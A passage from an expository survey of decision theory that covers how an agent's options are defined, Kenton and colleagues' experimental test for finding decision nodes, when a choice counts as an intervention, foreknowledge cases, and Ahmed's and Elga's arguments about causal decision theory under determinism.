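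Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are the decisions it can make. He imagines a hiker, Jane, who could in fact ford a raging creek but seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 6 and being swept away −100, and that she gives herself an 80% chance of getting across. If "Jane fords the creek" is an option, it has an expected value of 10 and beats turning back, because supposing that she fords the creek rules out her being swept away. If the option is deciding to ford it, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, and she should turn back. She clearly needs the second calculation. CDT has this problem as well as EDT, since setting the act variable to "across" also guarantees success.

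Hedden places three requirements on options. The agent must be able to carry them out, it must believe that it can, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. To support the last requirement, he imagines Jane, who can cross a creek, and a double with the same beliefs and desires who cannot. He thinks it would be strange if rationality required one to wade in and the other to go home, when neither could tell which she was. Only decisions seem to meet all three requirements.

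An agent cannot necessarily choose every value of the intention variable. Hedden discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a large sum for deciding now to drink a mildly harmful toxin later, whether or not the person then drinks it. If the intention is the decision node, causal decision theory would recommend forming the intention, collecting the money and not drinking the toxin. But people who expect to change their minds apparently can't form the intention.

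Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's requirements cannot all hold. For any agent at any moment, there could be another in exactly the same mental state who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. This duplicate has no time to do anything, not even make a decision, so it has no options under the first requirement, that agents be able to carry out their options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon keeps the first requirement and gives up the requirement that mental duplicates share options.

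Without the latter requirement, Hedden's argument that only decisions can be options fails. Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements under the agent's conscious control, such as what each muscle and mental faculty will do over the next moment. This very fine-grained act variable produces an enormous number of options, as Koon admits, although a full list of possible decisions would be about as long. But Koon's argument doesn't remove the problem that Jane illustrates, because a muscle can also fail, and an agent that treats the muscle's movement as given will overlook that possibility.

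In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) thinks that neither acts nor decisions can represent the choice, because an agent's options must distinguish everything it could choose without including anything it is unsure of. He borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle. The marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these settings. A description that gave the exact angles of his joints would, but he has no idea what those angles are.

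David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most detailed propositions that it can make true at will. Schwarz objects, in a separate post on his website, that options so defined include facts the agent has no control over. If I can make it true that I raise my hand, and Caesar did cross the Rubicon, then I can also make true the more detailed proposition that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. All my options would then imply that Caesar crossed, and I could not allow for the possibility that he didn't.

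Schwarz proposes giving each option a bare label. He assumes that beliefs and desires steer behaviour through internal "control states", much as a robot's software sends commands to its motors. The agent's probability function contains one label for each control state, and the label describes neither the state nor the movement that follows. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen when it selects each label. A robot might find that when it selects label L, it moves left 80% of the time and doesn't move the other 20%, and it might revise those figures on a slippery floor. In a causal graph, the decision node would take labels as its values and have an arrow to the act variable. Schwarz suggests that this might explain why people think of their choices as interventions, but he leaves the question open.

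His proposal handles Jane's doubts about the creek, because she can assign a probability to being swept away given the label she selects, but it doesn't handle doubts about whether she will get to select a label. If Jane suspects that a demon will strike her down just before she can decide to turn left, the probability of being struck given that she decides to turn left is zero, so the danger doesn't affect the calculation. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, defend a different stopping point, arguing that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it.

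On the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, CDT takes both boxes whether the variable for the choice is a decision, a muscle movement or a control state. All three occur when the agent chooses, after the predictor has made its forecast, so setting any of them leaves the forecast unchanged. (Wolfgang Spohn, who includes the agent's intention in a different kind of graph, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.) The debate matters more for whether the decision rule can stand for the choice. For Schwarz, an agent can do something only if some decision available to it would bring that about. No decision made on Tuesday brings about the rule that the predictor found on Monday, so on this view that rule is not an option on Tuesday. People who want CDT to set the rule have to reject this condition.

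### An experimental test for decisions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for decision nodes by experimenting on a system from the outside. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

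They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips on ice to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

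The experimenters first change where the cheese tends to be and give the mouse time to learn. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left, so its decision rule responds to the mechanism that places the cheese. They then stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If moving the cheese no longer changes the mouse's rule, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility. The mouse's position is neither, because the mouse adapts to changes in the ice only as long as its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

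Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph, including which variables are decisions, if five assumptions hold. Among other things, experimenters must be able to make the relevant changes in a way the agents can learn about. The agents must always respond optimally to those changes and never switch between equally good rules for no reason.

The test helps somewhat with the overheating computer. If the computer switches to the simple plan when overheating becomes more damaging, and stops doing so when its choice of computation no longer affects the heat, then that choice is a decision by this standard. This experiment would show what the computer takes into account. But the computer's designer wants to know what it ought to take into account, and a badly designed computer might ignore the heat altogether.

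The procedure's result also depends on where the experimenters draw the system's boundary. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its makers would have designed it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same goes for most systems that use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the training process adapts but the finished policy is usually frozen.

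Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. They consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision instead. They give sensible advice on choosing variables, such as knowing how to measure and change each one, but it doesn't single out one set.

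The test is least helpful in choosing between the act and the rule. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents. The first agent's act affects the second agent's payoff but not the first's, while the second agent's act affects the first agent's payoff. The first agent's decision rule can still influence its own payoff, because the second agent's rule responds to it. The procedure wrongly classifies the first agent's act as a chance event, and the assumption that agents respond optimally excludes agents that exploit this kind of influence. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule similarly affects the forecast. The act would still pass the test because it determines whether the agent gets the extra $1,000, but an agent that one-boxes for the sake of the forecast violates the assumptions that guarantee the procedure works.

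## When a decision counts as an intervention

Suppose everyone agrees that the act variable is the decision node. CDT then sets that variable from outside, even though an agent's decision has causes in its upbringing, its habits and the state of its brain. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has studied those causes. Anyone who defends the operation do(a) has to explain why it is a good model of a choice with such causes.

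### Conditions on an intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contrasts Pearl's account of interventions with one that James Woodward published in 2003. Woodward asks what an event must be like to count as an intervention on X, when the aim is to find out whether X affects Y. He gives four conditions:

- The event causes X.
- It takes full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
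- If it affects Y at all, it does so only through X.
- It is statistically independent of everything else that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

The coin flip that assigns treatment in a drug trial meets all four conditions. The last condition, which causes the most trouble in decision theory, requires the source of an act to be independent of the other causes of the outcome. A doctor who gives the drug to her sickest patients controls who takes it but violates this condition, because the severity of the illness influences both her choice and the patients' recovery.

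None of the conditions mentions agency. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations that sometimes determine how many boxes a person takes. These fluctuations qualify as interventions, but the person has no control over them, and they don't depend on what she believes or wants. It would be odd to recommend one-boxing or two-boxing to her based on what happens when a fluctuation makes her do it.

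Some ordinary decisions meet the conditions. Stern describes Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it doesn't influence her decision to dye her skin. Her decision is therefore an intervention, and she needn't treat the dye as a sign of coming fatigue. Cheryl's case is less clear. If her potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas by giving her a craving, her decision is not independent of the cause of her migraines.

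In Newcomb's problem, the decision seems to fail the last condition, because the predictor succeeds by examining something that also leads to the decision. In the randomised trial of do(D) that MacDermott and colleagues describe, the assignments meet that condition only because the predictor cannot foresee them. If the experimenters instead used a procedure whose results the predictor could foresee 99% of the time, they would find an advantage of $979,000 for one-boxing, when the effect they meant to measure is an advantage of $1,000 for two-boxing. Someone who makes up her own mind is in much the same position as the participants in this second trial.

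### One formula for both theories

Glymour and Meek use the independence of interventions to reinterpret the dispute between CDT and EDT. They add an intervention variable to Newcomb's problem with the values "make the person take one box", "make the person take both" and "don't intervene". This variable and the person's predisposition both cause the act but have no other connection, so the causal Markov condition makes the variable independent of the predisposition, and therefore of the forecast. The probability that the million is in the box is then the same whichever intervention the person conditions on, so taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

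Taking both boxes is CDT's verdict, but the formula is EDT's, since it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. If the person conditions on the act itself, the same formula favours taking one box. Glymour and Meek conclude that causal and evidential decision theorists share a rule and disagree about "whether an action is an intervention". They think the answer varies from one decision to another. Pearl holds that anyone making a genuine decision should regard herself as intervening.

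The proposal appeals to two-boxers who are uneasy about saying that Newcomb's problem merely rewards people for being irrational. Stern values it in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* because it would let them, like everyone else, choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. But a person who regards herself as intervening must also regard the prediction as uncorrelated with her choice, and so treat herself as an exception to the predictor's record. Stern grants in *The Chances of Choices* that she has no reason to think she is one.

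The two-boxer could reply, he writes, that a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors in the model causes it, and that the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the person should choose as if she were intervening, even though she is confident that she is not. This is consistent, but it gives her advice only for a situation she is probably not in. In his 2016 dissertation, Stern took the opposite view, that she has a decision to make as long as she doesn't know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides.

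Glymour and Meek's derivation also has a gap. The Markov condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent has to calculate with its own degrees of belief. An agent that is unsure of the chances could treat its own intervention as evidence about something it does not affect, as in the earlier example with two hypotheses about the chances.

This cannot happen if every hypothesis the agent takes seriously assigns the same chance to the agent choosing a given option, because the choice is then not evidence for one hypothesis over another. Stern considers two principles that would guarantee that the chances are the same. Under "chance transparency", a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of its chance of choosing each option. "Chance indifference" adds that those chances must be equal, so each of two options has a chance of 0.5. This second principle is very demanding, because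 people often come to a decision already inclined one way by their upbringing or personality, and by this standard they are not really choosing. Stern does not insist on either principle, but says that anyone who finds them too demanding may have the beginnings of a new argument against CDT.

### When the agent is unsure whether it is intervening

An agent could also assign a probability q to its choice being an intervention. Suppose that q is the same whichever act the agent chooses, and that when the choice is not an intervention, the forecast matches it 99% of the time. The expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem are then:

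- One box: q × $1,000,000p + (1 − q) × $990,000
- Both boxes: q × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) + (1 − q) × $11,000

The terms containing p cancel when we compare the two. One-boxing is better if (1 − q) × $979,000 is greater than q × $1,000, that is, if q is below 979/980, or about 0.999. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that she is not intervening should therefore take one box. Stern does the same calculation for a predictor that is right 95% of the time and gets a threshold of 899/900.

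The threshold is so high because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held $490,000, one-boxing would be better only for q below one half.

If the 99% is instead the predictor's record over everyone, interveners included, the record limits q. Suppose the same fraction q of one-boxers and of two-boxers are intervening. The predictor's forecasts for them are independent of their acts, so it expects one-boxing from the same proportion, f, of the interveners in each group. It is wrong about a fraction 1 − f of the intervening one-boxers and a fraction f of the intervening two-boxers, which adds q(1 − f) to the error rate for one-boxers and qf to the error rate for two-boxers. These contributions sum to q, and neither error rate exceeds 1%, so q is at most 2%. Someone who thinks the record applies to her as it does to anyone else is therefore far below the threshold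 for two-boxing.

The predictor can make mistakes even when no one is intervening. Stern describes a predictor that is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. People facing the boxes cannot influence the air pressure, so they should be certain that they are not intervening. The same is true if the errors are pure chance.

Stern rejects this average as a general rule because a decision can fail to be an intervention in more than one way. Suppose an obsession with Halloween tends to give children yellowish skin and get them ostracised at school, and Moriah suspects she has such an obsession. The obsession might be influencing her decision, so she has some reason to worry about being ostracised. She still knows that iron deficiency is not influencing it. But the average also brings in the correlation with fatigue, because its second term conditions on her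 skin colour, whatever the cause.

His replacement conditions on the intention instead. In each causal hypothesis K that the agent takes seriously, the intention has a definite place in the graph. It may be exogenous, or it may be an effect of something else in the model. The agent chooses the act a with the highest

Σ_K P(K) · V(intention to do a, K)

where V is the expected value of having that intention if K is true. Moriah's intention is independent of iron deficiency in every hypothesis she entertains, so fatigue drops out of the calculation. In Newcomb's problem, this rule gives the same figures as the simple average, provided that people always do what they intend.

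Under any rule of this kind, with the utilities used earlier, Cheryl should give up bananas unless she is more than about 91% sure that her decision is an intervention. Most people think she should eat them. Stern accepts a similar result for a smoker in a world where smoking is harmless and a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, although he acknowledges that almost all philosophers would tell this person to smoke. He suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening, and so overlook what their decision may reveal about their genes.

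A causal decision theorist can also refuse to average. For a follower of Lewis or Skyrms, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, even if the person's predisposition caused her decision. This version of CDT need not claim that choices are interventions. If it is tenable, CDT and EDT disagree both about the causes of choice, as Glymour and Meek thought, and about whether to count the evidence an act provides about something it does not influence.

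In *IDT again*, Schwarz recalls suggesting that interventionists could adopt this approach and treat acts as ordinary events, but says Stern persuaded him that it is not so easy. One obstacle is that a causal hypothesis of Stern's kind gives a graph and chances but may not specify what is in the box. Conditioning on the ordinary act within such a hypothesis brings back the 99% correlation.

### Correlations created by a common effect

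An act and an outcome can also correlate because the agent already knows about a common effect of their separate causes. Stern illustrates this with Muggsy, who lives on a planet where either of two genes can make a person short. One gene also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Smoking does not cause cancer there. Muggsy is short, would find smoking unpleasant and dreads cancer.

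Suppose that the smoking gene and the cancer gene are each present in 10% of people, independently of each other, and that a person is short if and only if he has at least one of them. Suppose also that 90% of people with the smoking gene smoke and 10% of the others do. Given that Muggsy is short, the probability that he has the cancer gene is about 0.53. If he learns that he smokes, the probability falls to about 0.18, because the smoking gene is then probably what made him short. If he learns that he does not smoke, it rises to about 0.90. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even though smoking is unpleasant and does nothing to protect him.

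Treating his options as interventions removes this reason. Intervening to smoke is not evidence that he has the smoking gene, so his probability of having the cancer gene stays at 0.53 whatever he does. In this case, Glymour and Meek's approach gives the same verdict as CDT.

It runs into trouble when the agent has evidence about the outcome of its own choice. Stern calls such choices "exotic". In his first example, an oracle tells a would-be smoker that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that his lungs will in fact blacken. He would enjoy smoking apart from the cancer. Versions of CDT differ on what he should do, but Stern thinks he should smoke, because his lungs will blacken anyway. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to such choices. The agent first supposes that it intervenes and then takes the news into account.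 Once the smoker knows that his lungs will blacken, he learns nothing more about cancer by supposing that he intervenes to smoke.

Stern's second example adds a gene that blackens the lungs but also makes people less susceptible to cancer. If the man abstains, the gene becomes a more likely explanation of his black lungs, so abstaining is evidence that he is less susceptible to cancer. This is true even if his choice is an intervention, because his lungs are a common effect of the intervention and the gene. Under CDT, this evidence should not affect his choice, since he has no influence over his genes, but the rule meant to deliver CDT's verdicts counts it as a reason to abstain.

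He gives a simpler example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows your front door lying flat tomorrow morning. If you leave the door alone, a burglary is the likely explanation. If you kick it down yourself, the probability of a burglary falls back to one in 1,000. Kicking the door hurts your foot and doesn't affect the burglar's choice, but if you condition on what the crystal ball showed, it looks like a good way to prevent a burglary.

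Stern's solution is to treat the news as the result of an intervention too. The agent reasons as if something unrelated to its choice, the burglar or its genes will cause the foreseen event. The event is then no longer evidence about its other possible causes, so the agent loses its reason to kick the door. This assumption can be accurate in everyday cases. For example, someone whose lungs are already black may be working from a medical study that records only the lungs' later state, which is in fact fixed independently of today's choice.

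In the other cases, it is not accurate. The crystal ball showed only that the door had fallen, not that it fell for reasons unrelated to kicking or burglary, and the usual Bayesian rule is to condition on exactly what one has learned. Stern therefore needs a different account of choice to justify the procedure. He takes it from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that for a person who is deliberating, any present act of will is irrelevant to the past. Stern extends this to whatever the agent regards as settled. That is normally part of the past, but an agent who trusts an oracle also regards part of the future as settled. To treat its choice as genuine, such an agent has to set aside the possibility that the choice causes the foreseen event.

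Stern adds Ramsey's requirement to the earlier one, that nothing else in the model causes the choice. Ramsey's requirement alone would not produce CDT's verdicts, because a smoker who does not know whether he has a cancer gene does not regard it as settled and could still treat his choice as evidence about it. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern appeals to chance indifference to explain why a genuine choice should have to meet both requirements. Conditioning on news about an effect of the choice would generally make one option more likely than another, so the choice would no longer be genuine.

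### Gallow's case for ordinary CDT

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that none of this calls for a new version of CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, and holds that it creates no problems for CDT beyond those that ordinary predictions already create.

In one of Hitchcock's examples, you and your sister will each open a Christmas present. One present contains a toy you both want, and the other contains a lump of coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them, which has no effect on who opens which. An oracle announces that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Under Hitchcock's procedure, you should put the sticker on your own present, because if you suppose you do this, the oracle's announcement implies that the toy is yours. Ordinary CDT ranks the two choices equally, because the sticker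 cannot change what is already in the presents.

Gallow compares the sticker case with a choice between two boxes with identical contents. Both contain $100 if a reliable predictor expected you to take the left one, and both contain $10 otherwise. EDT favours the left box, but causal decision theorists reply that your choice affects only what you can reasonably believe about the money. Someone who could see inside the boxes would think it pointless for you to pay $90 for the left one, just as someone who could see inside your present would think it pointless for you to pay $90 to put a sticker on it. A defender of Hitchcock can insist that the sticker case is different, but a causal decision theorist who has dismissed the appeal of the left box has little reason to trust the same appeal in the sticker case.

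Gallow agrees that some formulations of CDT mishandle foreknowledge. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you it will land tails. A formula that evaluates the bet using the coin's objective chances still gives it an expected gain of $25. Gallow attributes this to how the formula handles the supposition that you bet. Your betting has no influence on the coin, so supposing that you bet should leave the result as tails, which makes the bet a certain loss of $50.

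The same principle resolves the fallen door case. Gallow's formula first conditions on the crystal ball's news, which makes a burglary likely, and then evaluates what each act would cause. Since your kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks, a burglary is equally likely whether you kick or not, and kicking only hurts your foot. CDT reaches this verdict without Stern's way of updating. The difficulty arises when you suppose the intervention first and condition on the news afterwards.

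Gallow's approach gives a more complicated answer for the smoker whose lungs will blacken. If he is going to smoke, his smoking may be what blackens them, in which case abstaining would have kept them clean. The strength of his reason to abstain therefore depends on how likely he thinks he is to smoke. Gallow regards this dependence as a defect in CDT, but an old one that also appears in cases involving ordinary predictions.

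Gallow has also applied Stern's procedure to agents who are certain that their present choice causes the event they foresee. Stern replies that these agents are not making a genuine choice, so the standards of practical rationality do not apply and it doesn't matter what they do. A smoker who is certain that his own choice will blacken his lungs therefore gets no advice, even though he may still be wondering whether to light the cigarette.

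## Interventions on a choice that is already determined

Everyone in the debate over foreknowledge assumes that an agent can suppose it acts differently while leaving most of the world as it is, but an agent that regards itself as a deterministic physical system has trouble doing this. Laws of nature are deterministic if the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, settles its state at every other time. Suppose a robot subject to such laws will raise its arm, and it asks what would happen if it kept the arm down. The actual past and laws together imply that the arm goes up, so no consistent scenario contains that past, those laws and a lowered arm.

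The robot therefore has to change something else. It could imagine a past that differs all the way back, perhaps only in microscopic detail. It could imagine different laws. Or it could keep the past as it was until just before the act and imagine a local violation of the laws, such as one circuit switching when it should not. (Strictly speaking, this also changes the laws, because a law is a regularity without exceptions.) Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) traces the problem to the fact that the past and the laws are outside the agent's control but together logically imply the act, which is within its control.

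The formula for the operation do(a) gives probabilities for the other variables, but it doesn't specify what would have to be different in the world for the agent to act differently.

### Nearest worlds

In David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that Lewis counts a world as most similar if it matches ours until shortly before A and then departs from it through a "small miracle", an event that our laws of nature rule out. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010) gives the example of Richard Nixon not pressing a button on his washing machine. In the most similar worlds where he does press it, history matches ours until a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in ours.

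Cian Dorr prefers an ordering on which the nearest world obeys our laws throughout and resembles ours in its large-scale history, but differs in its microscopic history. To see the appeal, suppose that a philosopher named Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's ordering, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and he would have spent his career on a mistake.

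The ordering matters to CDT because imaging moves each world's probability to the nearest world where the agent performs the act. Huber's result linking interventions to imaging doesn't determine which ordering of whole physical worlds a causal model represents. Returning to Lewis's dependency hypotheses doesn't help either. McNamara quotes Brian Hedden's point that a full specification of what the agent cannot influence may include the past and the laws, and so imply which act the agent performs. The utility of any other act under that hypothesis is then undefined.

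### Ahmed's two bets

Ahmed devised bets in which the ordering determines what CDT recommends. In one of these, the bet on the laws, L is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) presents the agent as a scientist who is almost certain of L and must endorse or deny it in the conclusion of a paper. She cares only about being right, which has a utility of 1.

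Suppose that her probability for L is 0.99 and that, whether or not L is true, she gives herself a 50% chance of endorsing it. If the laws stay fixed when she supposes a different act, endorsing scores 0.99 and denying 0.01. On Lewis's ordering, the calculation is stranger:

- With probability 0.495, L is true and she endorses it. She is right. If she had denied L, a small miracle would have made L false, so she would have been right then too.
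- With probability 0.495, L is true and she denies it. She is wrong. If she had endorsed L, a small miracle would have made it false, so she would still have been wrong.
- With probability 0.01, L is false. Assuming that a different act would not make it true, she is right only if she denies it.

Endorsing L therefore scores 0.495 and denying it scores 0.505. The difference of 0.01 equals her probability that L is false, and it is the same however likely she is to endorse L. Almost nobody thinks she should deny a theory she is 99% sure of.

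In the bet on the past, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that she will win $1 if she takes Bet 2 and lose $1 if she takes Bet 1. But she cannot influence the distant past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whatever that past was. On Lewis's ordering, CDT recommends Bet 1.

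Ahmed then relabels the columns. In all the worlds that Lewis's ordering makes relevant, Bet 1 loses $1 if the laws hold and wins $10 if they are broken, while Bet 2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they are broken. Bet 1 is thus a bet at ten to one against laws that Suzie is certain will hold. The recommendations under each ordering are as follows:

| What stays fixed | Bet on the laws | Bet on the past |
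|---|---|---|
| The past, with a small miracle before the act | Deny L (0.505 against 0.495) | Bet 1 (better by $9) |
| The laws, with a different past | Endorse L (0.99 against 0.01) | Bet 2 ($1 against −$1) |

A two-boxer might reply that the bet on the past is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and that Suzie should take Bet 1 for the same reason that she should take both boxes. Ahmed answers that even committed causal decision theorists preferred Bet 2 when he presented the case to them in seminars and pubs. Their preference is weak evidence about what is rational, but it suggests that they find causal decision theory's verdict harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem.

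Ahmed also argues that giving up determinism doesn't help. In his indeterministic version, the laws make it only 80% likely that Suzie's act matches some past state. Bet 1 now wins $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. Bet 1 is still better by $2 whatever the past was like, but people who take it lose an average of 20 cents, while people who take Bet 2 gain an average of 20 cents. This version is less of an embarrassment for CDT, because it is so close to Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor that a two-boxer can accept CDT's recommendation of Bet 1.

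### Elga's proof

Keeping the laws fixed seems to give the right answer in both of Ahmed's bets, but someone who two-boxes because the agent can't influence the past has reason to keep the past fixed too. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no way of supposing an act can satisfy both demands.

Elga's agent can raise its hand or keep it down, and it assigns L a probability above one half. In the first problem, the agent endorses L by raising its hand and denies L by keeping it down. In the second, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that L and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together imply that the agent raises its hand. The agent receives a prize M if H is true and a further prize T if it keeps its hand down. Since the agent cannot influence H, it should keep its hand down according to the two-boxer's argument, however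 large M is and however small T is.

The proof covers every theory that scores an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms and Lewis. It requires only that supposing an act produces an ordinary probability function in which that act has probability 1. Write P₁ for the probabilities on the supposition that the hand goes up and P₂ for those on the supposition that it stays down. Elga's algebra comes down to this:

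1. If the hand goes up and L is true, then H is true. So P₁(L) ≤ P₁(H).
2. Supposing that the hand goes up must not make H more likely. Otherwise a large enough M would outweigh T, and the theory would recommend raising the hand. So P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H).
3. If the hand stays down and H is true, then L is false. So P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not L).
4. Therefore P₁(L) ≤ P₂(not L), which means that endorsing L scores no higher than denying it.

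The intuitive answer to the bet on the laws requires the opposite, so we must either reject at least one of the verdicts or abandon the whole method of scoring acts by supposition. The agent also cannot keep its probabilities for both L and H unchanged when it supposes an act. If its probability for L is 0.9 whichever act it supposes, its probability for H must be at least 0.9 when it supposes that the hand goes up and at most 0.1 when it supposes that the hand stays down.

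EDT avoids the conflict among the three assumptions by rejecting two-boxing. Elga, who considers himself a causal decision theorist, finds each assumption attractive and doesn't say which to give up.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the algebra but argues that it doesn't refute CDT. Elga compares two problems that an agent faces with the same initial probabilities. Fusco points out that the prizes on offer may change what the agent expects to do, which can change its other probabilities before it acts. She treats the laws as a predictor. As the agent becomes more confident that it will raise its hand, it also becomes more confident that the past and the laws "predicted" this.

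She illustrates the idea with someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would leave. He is initially 75% confident that he will stay and that the predictor forecast this. For CDT, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and leaving is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. He therefore leans towards staying, which makes him more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and so staying looks even better.

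Suppose he faces a different offer with the same initial probabilities. A predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and $5 is waiting for him in Secaucus whatever she forecast. Leaving is therefore better by $5 in either case. As he rides the bus, he becomes confident that she forecast that he would leave and that the $20 is not in his account.

The same initial probabilities lead him to stay in one problem and leave in the other, but by the time he acts, his probabilities differ between the two. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, not that an agent who starts with one set cannot rationally make both. If the person faces both offers at once, the payoffs add up and he has a new problem. Leaving is then worth $23.75 and staying $22.50 on his initial probabilities, but neither is better under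 both forecasts, so CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't determine which he should choose.

This works for New Jersey, but it doesn't seem to work for the laws. Fusco also holds that keeping the hand down is better in Newcomb on the past whatever the agent expects itself to do. It must then be better relative to the probabilities the agent has when it finishes deliberating about the bet on the laws. Elga's proof applies to those probabilities too, so they cannot favour endorsing L. In the scientist's case, for example, denying L was better by 0.01 on Lewis's ordering however likely she was to endorse it, so becoming surer that she will endorse it cannot reverse the verdict.

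The New Jersey case lacks this difficulty because the predictor can be wrong. Supposing that the person leaves after being forecast to stay only makes the forecast false, and no prize depends on whether it is true. In the bet on the laws, supposing that the agent departs from what L predicted makes L false, and the agent is betting on L. To recommend endorsing L, Fusco would have to hold the laws fixed in that problem and the past fixed in the other. She takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks the practical advice doesn't depend on it.

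### Versions of causal decision theory that respect the laws

Williamson and Sandgren want to keep both the laws and the past fixed. In one of their proposals, the nearest world can be an impossible one, where the laws and the past are the same as ours and imply that the agent does one thing, but the agent does another. To keep such suppositions from introducing needless impossibilities, they count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. The scientist's bet then depends only on whether L is true, and endorsing it scores 0.99. Elga's proof doesn't apply because the agent gives positive probability to the combinations that the proof rules out. The proposal requires a theory of probability and value that covers contradictory situations.

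Williamson and Sandgren instead read the bet as being about whether L holds in the actual world. Even if L would have been false had the scientist acted differently, it would not follow that L is actually false. They argue that if the bet is about whichever world would have resulted, the decision is not coherent, because the agent's act would affect which dependency hypothesis is true.

They reject Dorr's ordering as a basis for CDT because it moves the problem from the laws to the past. Suppose a scientist is certain of determinism and 99% sure that the universe was once in some exact state H. If a different act implies a different past, she would do no worse by denying H, for the same reason that the scientist on Lewis's ordering would do no worse by denying L. Dorr can fairly say that few people care about the exact arrangement of atoms in the distant past, but someone with money on it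 would care, and CDT would recommend that she bet against her own evidence.

In the bet on the past, Bet 1 still comes out better than Bet 2 if everything is held fixed. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) address this case by separating suppositions that are relevant to deliberation from those that are not. Elga describes their theory as excluding combinations of acts and states that conflict with the laws, which leaves losing $1 as the only possible result of Bet 1 and winning $1 as the only possible result of Bet 2.

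For McNamara, what stays fixed depends on the context, but it must be causally independent of the choice and compatible with every option. In the bet on the laws, the relevant question is whether L is true, so L stays fixed and the agent should endorse it. In the bet on the past, one can divide the possibilities by whether P is true or by whether the laws hold, and these divisions favour different bets. McNamara holds neither fixed, so his theory agrees with EDT and recommends Bet 2. It still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Dividing the possibilities by whether the forecast is correct would favour one-boxing if the predictor is reliable, but his theory excludes this division because the forecast's correctness depends causally on the agent's choice.

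McNamara's theory explains more of our intuitions than a single ordering does. It also makes the omission in CDT more obvious, because the agent now needs to know which questions are relevant before it can suppose anything.

### Leaving the laws and the remote past out of the graph

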